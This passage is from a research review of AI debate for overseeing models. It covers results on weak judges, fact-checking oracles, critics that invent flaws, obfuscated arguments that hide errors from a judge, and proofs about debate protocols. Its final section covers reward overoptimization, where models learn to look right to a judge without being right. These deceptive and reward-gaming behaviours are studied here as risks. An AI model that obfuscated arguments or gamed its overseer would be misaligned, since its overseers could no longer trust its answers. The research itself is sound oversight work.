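The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, according to a review of transcripts.

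| Debater / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 100% → 100% |
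| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 67% → 53% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairings. It made no detectable difference for the last two, though the experiment could have missed a benefit smaller than about three to five points. In the successful pairings, the main improvement was that judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards bad work, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Opus 4.5 also rejected many correct solutions when it saw only the answer, and the critic's opening raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33 points.

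Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats a criticism as something to check. For example, if a critic objects that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can work through the program with that input. A judge that only records that the critic found a problem and the proposer denied it is treating the objection as testimony instead of checking it.

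Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and less than one point better in the smaller Qwen pairing. Both judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. The models' general ability doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and benefited greatly, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming tasks and did not benefit. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage is not enough for a critic to help.

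The evidence is stronger for the first condition than for the second. The researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, the model already playing the proposer and critic. The new judge scored 80.5 with consultancy, up from 69.2 for the smaller judge, while its score with debate was almost unchanged at 83.7. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about three, as expected if the critic helps mainly by supplying ability the judge lacks. No comparable test isolates the second condition. It held or failed along with the first in all five pairings, so its separate effect can't be determined from these results.

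The checking rates in the table also cover only verdicts that the judge got right. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reports what happened when the critic was wrong. For Qwen3.5-35B, which had appeared to check nearly everything, recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is expected, because questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. Still, the researchers conclude that the judge was probably often just approving the critic's view, despite instructions to solve the problem itself.

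In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic itself, so an operator who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. The judge is useful mainly if the critic might be dishonest, and these experiments did not include a dishonest critic. In the discussion of the update, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 debate study with human experts, also objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer is part of an elaborate grading system, and that research on oversight should test debaters who are trying to win. The researchers replied that they planned to train models in both settings.

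### Do rebuttals matter?

The two rounds of speeches between the proposer and critic after the critic's opening made no measurable difference in the successful pairings. Judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. In the update, which added competition mathematics, the smallest judge scored 62.5 after the opening and 57.5 after the full debate.

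In the theory of debate, later turns matter because each reply is supposed to narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it. Disputes about a program or a grid may not need narrowing, because one failing input or one mismatched cell can be decisive. A single fact is less likely to settle a dispute about the causes of economic growth. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to such subjects, and they note that rebuttals might still be useful in training even if they don't change verdicts. But for checking answers to problems with verifiable solutions, they recommend asking an independent critic once, which takes less compute.

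On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant did not significantly help the judge in the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the score in the smaller pairing by 5.6 points, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

### How scores and baselines change the result

Macro-F1 can also exaggerate the advantage of debate. Suppose that half of the proposed answers are correct and two judges guess at random. If one accepts half of the answers and the other accepts 90%, their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and about 0.40, although both are right half of the time. If consultancy makes judges more likely to accept answers, it can therefore lower their macro-F1 even when their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones is unchanged. Michael also raised this problem.

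Elasky and colleagues responded by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real ones did. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judges' acceptance rates accounted for about one point of debate's 14-point advantage. They also used Youden's J, the share of correct answers that a judge accepts minus the share of incorrect ones. J is 0 for any judge that guesses at random, however often it accepts answers. Debate's advantage on this measure remained significant in all the successful pairings. In accuracy, debate's advantage was smaller but still substantial, at 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing and about 11 points each for Gemini and Opus.

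The instructions given to the judge mattered more. The original prompt told it to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B scored 77.4 after consultancy instead of 69.2, while its score after debate barely changed. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7.3, so about half of it had come from the original prompt lowering the judge's score after consultancy.

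One of the mathematics results counts as a success only against some baselines. The update reports that debate helped in five of eight pairings, including gpt-oss on mathematics, where the judge scored 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy. But the same judge scored 75.0 when it saw the answer with no argument, so debate only avoided the harm that consultancy had done. In the first three pairings in the table, debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points.

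*VeRA* (2026) reports an even larger benefit from debate. It compared a single judge with a debate system, using GPT-5.2 to classify 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rose from 55.1% with the single judge to 92.5% with debate. Wrong answers accepted per run fell from about 25 to three, and correct answers rejected fell from about 28 to 21.

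The single judge was a weak baseline. It was about 73% accurate, but rejecting every answer would have been 70% accurate, because only 58 of the 195 were correct. The debate system used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one. The whole system works better than the single judge, but this comparison can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of extra computation. The researchers could test this by having the single judge examine each answer 25 times and combining its verdicts.

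### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested AI judges with debaters who had to defend assigned sides. The judges already knew most of the answers, which left limited room for improvement. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could have been chance (p = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

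Hearing both sides argued equally well can hurt a judge that usually knows the answer more than it can help. If the judge starts out right on 85 of 100 questions, debate can correct at most 15 errors, while a persuasive false argument could mislead it on any of the other 85. If the judge can't recognize the false arguments, its accuracy will tend towards 50%, as Gemma's did.

Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. When Sonnet 4 was given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. When it was given a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly after debate, from 91% to 93%, but fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. For this model, debate seems to have supplied arguments for whatever the judge already believed, while consultancy could shift its answers in either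 direction. Other models did not all follow this pattern. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. Instructing a model to believe something also imitates real belief imperfectly, because the model may stick to the belief only because it was told to.

When panels of three Sonnet 4 judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% after the debate to 44%. Judges in the minority gave up their view far more often than judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right tended to give way more often than those who were wrong, despite being more confident on average. Counting independent votes worked better than forcing agreement, but did not significantly improve on the judges' accuracy before the debate.

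### When a few fact-checks do harm

In a small 2026 experiment, judges did worse when they could check some of the facts, even though this is an obvious remedy for a judge that can't evaluate an argument. *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a proposal on the research-funding site Manifund to repeat and extend the work, describes the design. The experimenter wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds with the help of an AI model, and had one debater argue for the right answer to a question about them and another for a wrong one. Only the debaters could read the description, but in some debates the judge could ask another model, the "oracle", whether the text supported particular statements, and it would answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

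The debaters and the larger judge were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and the smaller judge was Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39. The larger judge made about 30 mistakes with two checks, compared with six without checks. It made none with 20 checks, but it would probably have made no more than one mistake in 39 debates even without checks.

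About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes happened because the oracle appeared to contradict an honest debater whose statement was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether there had been a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

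A different mistake accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as support for the whole argument. In the running example, the report's defender might say that the data on page 61 come from national statistical offices. The official confirms this and trusts the defender more, although the country still appears twice.

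A judge shouldn't give much weight to an oracle confirming or refuting a single statement. Suppose that 95% of an honest debater's statements are true, and 80% of a dishonest one's, since a good liar says mostly true things. If the judge starts out undecided and the oracle confirms one statement, the judge should become only 54% confident that the debater is honest (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). Refuting a statement is more informative. With a perfect oracle, one "no" should make the judge 80% confident that the debater is dishonest (0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05)). But if the oracle also answers "no" to one true statement in ten, that figure drops to 66%.

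From the arguments alone, the larger judge was right about 50 times for every time it was wrong. On these assumptions, one "no" against the side it favoured should reduce those odds to about 27 to 1, so the judge should keep its verdict. If it switches sides, it has given a single unreliable check more weight than the rest of the debate.

The experiment is too small, and its models too old, to show that current judges would make the same mistakes. The first problem came largely from the design of the oracle, and a better one might remove it. The Manifund proposal acknowledges that the whole effect could be an artefact of the design, and it proposes testing stronger models and a better oracle. The second problem is harder to blame on the oracle, because even a perfectly accurate one would confirm irrelevant truths, and the judge would still have to choose which statements were worth checking.

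### Critics that invent flaws

A critic can also mislead the judge by reporting a flaw that isn't there. This happened in early work on CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model for finding bugs in AI-written code. Elasky and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that such critics helped human reviewers find real errors but sometimes invented problems.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of programs contain a serious bug, and a critic reports a problem in 80% of those programs and in 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 programs, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, so only about 30% of its reports are right. If the judge always believes the critic, it will reject more good programs than bad ones, but if it learns to ignore the critic, it will miss the 40 real bugs.

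When critics were wrong in the May 2026 experiments, they had usually approved a bad solution rather than rejected a good one, especially on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They could agree with the proposer, so they had no need to make up an objection. A debater with an assigned side, or a critic rewarded for every flaw it reports, has a reason to find fault with good work.

Judges sometimes invented flaws themselves. In a sample of programming tasks, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had accepted a solution after the critic's opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though both the proposer and the critic thought it was correct. The judge had often made up a counterexample and got the arithmetic wrong while working through it. The original prompt, which told the judge to be sceptical and check independently, seems to have encouraged this. Checking a claim helps only if the judge can check it correctly,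 so telling a weak judge to be more careful can make its judgments worse.

A right-or-wrong verdict doesn't show whether a critic has found the real flaw. A critic may correctly reject the report on quantitative easing over its statistical method and never notice the duplicated country. That counts as a success in most of these experiments, but anyone who followed the criticism would fix the wrong thing. To test whether critics find the real flaw, researchers need examples in which experts have marked exactly where the reasoning goes wrong.

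*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Each contains questions with long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with specific errors. Leading models differed in how well they could criticise these solutions. That variation is useful for experiments because a model that does poorly on one dataset can act as the judge and a better one as the critic. It also means that an operator can't assume a generally strong model will criticise a particular kind of work well. Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the critic with the judge on the intended task before using debate to assign rewards. If the work has no reliable answer key, that comparison would first require the kind of expert annotation that oversight is supposed to make unnecessary.

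## Can a false argument be made too complex to refute?

A critic can show that a program is wrong with a single input on which it fails, but refuting a long argument about the economy may require finding one flawed step among hundreds. Debate is meant to spare the judge this search by giving an opponent a reason to find the flawed step and point it out, but the opponent may not be able to find it either.

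### What perfect debaters could settle

The board game Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, shows why debate is powerful. On a large board, nobody can work out which player should win from a given position. But if two perfect players finish the game, the one who can force a win will do so, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Hex belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that perfect debaters can settle, according to the result by Irving and colleagues described earlier.

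Debaters can locate an error in a long argument by repeatedly halving it. If a conclusion requires 1,000 subclaims to be true and one is false, the honest debater names the half that contains the error in each round, and after ten rounds the judge has only one subclaim to check. This works only if the honest debater picks the right half every time.

Barnes and Christiano extended this result with a rule called cross-examination, described in *Debate update* (2020). The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate moved on to, so a dishonest debater can't adjust its answers to fit. With this rule, perfect debaters could settle questions whose full justification is exponentially long, provided a person could follow each step.

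Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob must know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and nobody has a quick way to count the primes below a number that is hundreds of digits long. Bob could find the answer with unlimited computing power, but a real debater would have to guess.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions and used ambiguous words, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. But a dishonest debater could often still build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and the researchers found no rule to prevent this. Both debaters knew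 that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could only tell the judge that each step had a small chance of being the bad one.

The standard example of an obfuscated argument comes from number theory. Suppose two debaters are asked whether a number is prime, and the number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know that it has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which.

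The report on quantitative easing could present the same difficulty. Suppose its conclusion depends on 1,000 subclaims, exactly one of which is false. The challenger is confident that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it has seen thousands of similar reports, but it can't tell which subclaim is false. If it contests one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Repeatedly halving the list doesn't help, because the challenger would have to guess the correct half ten times in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Repeating the debate with random guesses would take about 3,000 attempts to reach a 95% chance of finding the error, while checking every subclaim would take only 1,000 checks.

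The judge learns very little from such a debate, because nearly every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, just as every step in a sound one is. If the judge starts out thinking the two are equally likely, then checks 100 of the 1,000 subclaims and finds no error, the judge should be only about 53% confident that the argument is sound.

If a judge rejected every long argument that the challenger said contained an error somewhere, a dishonest challenger could defeat a sound argument by saying this about it. If 80 of 100 long arguments are sound and 20 hide an error, rejecting them all throws out 80 sound arguments, while accepting them all rewards 20 flawed ones. The judge can't identify the dishonest side by length either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments from their physics debates that had about 30 steps each with less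 than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The honest debater can only reply that the challenger would have found an error if there were one. Barnes and Christiano expect this reply to work in the example about factors. Failing to find a factor of a large number is almost no evidence that none exists, but a proof that the quick test is reliable is much easier to check, so failing to find a mistake in it is evidence that the proof is correct. They therefore don't think the example would defeat debate in practice. The reply is harder to make in physics. An expert may distrust an argument because experience with many similar problems makes its approach look unpromising, and a judge without that experience has no way to check this.

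Barnes and Christiano support their case with examples of arguments, not a count of how often judges were fooled. They also found the tactic less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to cause confusion. The trials therefore show that skilled people can build obfuscated arguments on ordinary physics questions, but not how often this would decide a debate.

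Barnes and Christiano still concluded that debate can do much less than originally hoped. The judge can't trust an argument if a random search would probably miss an error in it, so debaters can rely only on arguments that are short enough to search or that stay correct unless many steps are wrong. In complexity theory terms, debaters with realistic limits can settle only questions in MA, the class for which a complete proof of manageable length exists and a checker with access to random numbers can verify it quickly. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions fall outside this limit, because experts often know things they couldn't justify to a layperson in any reasonable number of steps. They expect iterated amplification to have the same weakness, since it also relies on breaking a question into parts.

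### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to stop dividing the argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first debater writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The second debater points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The paper's example is a legal contract, in which every passage has to be right because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

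The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The judge examines a fixed number of steps, however long the contract is. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem directly would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The second debater can find hidden errors because a person could judge each step, and the debater can predict that judgment. If there are 1,000 steps, it checks them all and finds the false one.

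The drawback is that someone has to write those steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI programmer that would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A model may also have learned shortcuts that no person could follow. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a model that solves a problem in a modest number of steps, while a solution that people can judge might be as long as all of the model's training text.

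Writing out only the parts that the debaters dispute can shorten a debate, but it doesn't help a challenger that can't tell which step is false. Suppose a model's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full argument would have a million steps, while a debate in two stages would need only 2,000, for the model's 1,000 steps and the explanation of whichever one the challenger picks. But the challenger can't check the model's steps by predicting a person's judgement, because a person couldn't judge them. If it doesn't know which step is false, it has to demand the explanation of all 1,000.

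Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest letting the challenger set test questions whose answers it already knows. In the example about factors, it could multiply two large primes it has chosen and ask the first debater which range contains one of them. A debater that can't answer has no good basis for claiming that some other number has no factors in a given range. This works only if the challenger can create questions that it can answer and that resemble the disputed ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that the approach succeeds in some of their examples and fails in others.

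### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, keeps the division into subclaims but changes who has to find a mistake. It proceeds as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
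4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, Bob's earlier probability for a claim is compared with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. If the two differ and Alice correctly predicted the direction, she gains a reward proportional to the gap and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, his earlier probability is compared with the human verdict instead.

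Alice now earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can find. In the earlier argument with 1,000 subclaims, one of them false, Bob no longer needs to know which one it is. He can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9% probability of being true. To earn much, Alice would have to pick a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong, and she doesn't know where the error is either. Almost any subclaim she picks will be true, so Bob will be off by a tenth of a percentage point. If she hides the error again among another 1,000 subclaims in the next round, he will be off by about one in a million.

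*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that Bob can do this for any strategy of Alice's with computing effort comparable to hers. On average over many questions, she can't distinguish his probabilities from the truth. But the bound on Bob's effort includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims that is about a billion, so in practice Alice must divide each claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the correct answers, which no one would have in practice, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would produce one.

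### Why some true arguments lose

Bob may be the dishonest one. Suppose all 1,000 subclaims are true and Alice says so. Bob can still claim that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9% probability of being true. Alice knows he is wrong, but on any subclaim she picks, his probability is off by only 0.1 percentage points. An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument would give the same probabilities, so the two situations are indistinguishable under the rules.

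To win with a true claim, Alice therefore needs a stable decomposition, meaning one in which small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't do much to the conclusion. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than ε, a decomposition is ρ-stable when

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ is better, since it means that errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion less. When a conclusion is true only if all 1,000 of its subclaims are true, ρ is 1,000, because an error of 0.001 on each subclaim can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty.

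A conclusion that depends on a majority can be far more stable. Suppose the report on quantitative easing claims only that most of 600 published studies found a benefit, and suppose 400 did. Bob would have to discredit 100 of those 400 to remove the majority. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he must give each of the 400 studies a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice can pick any of them and show that his estimate is off by 25 percentage points. Here ρ is 4, and it stays 4 for any number of studies if two-thirds are favourable.

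Instability comes from having many places where a single error would invalidate the argument. A conclusion that depends on one piece of evidence can still be stable. If everyone knows that the conclusion depends entirely on the estimate on page 61, ρ is 1, because Bob can't misjudge the conclusion without misjudging that estimate by just as much.

When Alice has no stable decomposition, she loses on average even if her claim is true and she could answer every subclaim correctly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, since an honest Bob can still beat false claims. That is a reasonable choice if the alternative is to reward arguments with hidden errors, but it still penalizes a whole class of true arguments. Training would teach a model to drop correct answers that it can't defend with a stable decomposition. An operator who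 needs those answers would have to get them through some other kind of oversight, which may have no protection against obfuscation.

Mathematical proofs belong to this class, because one bad line can ruin a proof. The paper suggests leaving them to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. But the legal contract that motivated doubly-efficient debate is just as fragile if one wrong passage makes the whole contract wrong, and no software can check whether a legal passage means what its drafters intended.

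The paper's main theorem, which gives this guarantee, was wrong in the first version because of how that version defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it with a new definition.

### A protocol that can't be much improved

Also in 2026, the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. The structure of the argument determines how likely he is to pick each one.

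Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support her claim, when in fact no majority does. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks one at random from those she counted as support, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misdescribed paper. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single wrong one would overturn the majority. When an argument needs all n of its subclaims to be true, Bob's chance of finding a single error by picking at random is only one in n. Bob can object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if her count is right. Li and colleagues defend this as natural when each step relies on imprecise human judgement.

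The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. Prover-estimator debate rewards truth on average over many questions, so it could fail on a particular one. The new guarantee covers every individual question. If Alice's answer is false, each run of the debate exposes her with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, that minimum is one in 1,024, so about 3,000 runs would catch her with 95% probability. That is few compared with the size of the whole argument, which would contain about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level if each claim had 99 parts.

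The second improvement is in training, which Li and colleagues expect to be more stable. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways, so he has to keep adapting to her. In the new protocol, each side's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them.

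Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol could do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, something it can question but not look inside. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of ρ, the number of queries to human judgement needed to find an error grows in proportion to ρᵈ, even with an honest Bob who can see the entire argument. Some of these queries can be Bob's predictions of what a person would say. The result applies question by question, which is why the researchers call their protocol "instance-optimal".

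### Could a single AI system do the same?

The fact that human judgement is a black box is also why debate uses two AI systems. In 1992, Adi Shamir showed that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the answer to any question in PSPACE. The method rewrites the question as algebra and tests it at random numerical points. This can't work if the question involves human judgement, because a person can say whether a contract clause is fair but can't give a judgement at a numerical point that stands for neither yes nor no.

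A result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Unlike Shamir's result, the debate result of Irving and colleagues relativises. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argued that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement rules out much of the most powerful theory in the field, because using that theory would require something like the source code of human judgement.

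Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose a method that uses only one prover. They object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of which has a reason to be truthful, and that both conditions may fail in practice. Their method requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements is wrong. The checker can then test a random sample of the judgements. If a false conclusion requires more than 1% of them to be wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including a wrong one.

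So stability is still needed without a second debater. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method with a single prover can relativise for all computations. When a result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to verify them all. Li and colleagues point out that an argument that is robust by Chen's definition also has low sensitivity by their own.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes, and suggest that many tasks could achieve it through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote protects against occasional mistakes, but it doesn't make a fragile argument robust. If three people judge each of 1,000 necessary steps, two wrong answers on the same step can still overturn the conclusion. That is two answers out of 3,000, a smaller share than the one in 1,000 that would be enough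 with a single judge per step. An argument becomes robust when it rests on many separate pieces of evidence and still holds if some of them turn out to be wrong.

### What nobody has tested

The theory now specifies which arguments a debate can check efficiently, but not how many real questions have such arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* mentions the hope that relevant problems are either precise and checkable by software or empirical and supported by plenty of overlapping evidence. The report on quantitative easing would fit neither group neatly. A count of studies is stable, but many of those studies may use the same data or the same statistical assumption. The case that any one of them is sound may also need dozens of steps, all of which have to hold. Alice needs only one stable argument for her claim, so a skilled debater might find one even when the obvious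 argument is fragile. To measure how often this is possible, people or models would have to try it on many real questions.

It's also uncertain whether models would learn to produce obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats the physics trials as evidence that debaters are likely to use them in some settings. But the people in those trials adopted the tactic after the researchers had blocked easier ones, and a model in training might do well enough with ambiguity or confident language that it never needs obfuscation. On the other hand, a model could learn the tactic without intending to deceive. It could break a question into parts it can't answer, guess, and be rewarded because nobody found the wrong guess. Experiments with programs and puzzles reveal little about this, since one failing example is enough to refute a wrong answer.

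The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate didn't get far enough for obfuscation to appear. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, all very small by current standards, on questions about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training hardly changed the prover. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

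Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in practice, not just to a lack of scale. Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that the models were too weak to break up a claim or estimate a probability. They acknowledge that they used shallow debates and did not measure obfuscation. The experiment does confirm that training may not find a good strategy even when one exists.

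UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among its safety case's requirements. Guan and Hou recommend getting models to produce coherent subclaims and reasonable probabilities before testing them on long arguments in which the experimenters have hidden a flaw.

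## Does training against an overseer teach a model to be right or to look right?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI systems had not trained against the judge they faced. This matters because a judge's accuracy depends on the answers it sees, and training changes those answers.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 correct and 5 wrong, so 90% of the accepted answers are correct. The model then trains on these verdicts, and its wrong answers become so persuasive that the judge accepts half of them. The judge now accepts 45 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, so only 64% of the accepted answers are correct.

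The judge has not changed and would do as well as before on the original answers. The model is still right half of the time, but the judge now accepts 70% of its answers instead of 50%. Because training rewards acceptance, the reward goes up, which will look like progress to an operator watching it.

A model can learn to look right without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whichever variations in its answers the judge accepts. For example, a model that writes reports on quantitative easing may count a country twice. If it can learn to avoid this error and the judge notices the difference, training will make the reports more accurate. If either condition fails, a more confident summary may be the only change that raises the reward. Similarly, rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

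### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is optimised too far against an imperfect reward. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict the gold model's preferences, then optimised a version of GPT-3 to score well with the proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

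They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The gold score followed a different curve in each case:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to 0 for the model before optimisation. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their starting values. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. α reflects how quickly the true gains come, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation erodes them. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the chosen answers are worse than the original model's, although the proxy rates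 them more highly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

true gain = proxy gain × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

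With equal variances, half of every apparent gain would be real, and the gold score would never fall. For it to fall, something else must happen, such as a cue that stops working. A proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, for example, and training may then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

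Overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences.

The amount of preference data sets a limit too, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

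√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the operator allows. While K is small, more optimisation brings real gains. Once K is well past log M, the data can't support any further gain, and the model risks learning the proxy's mistakes. More data raises the limit very slowly. By this formula, going from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 3%.

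### Do people fall for it?

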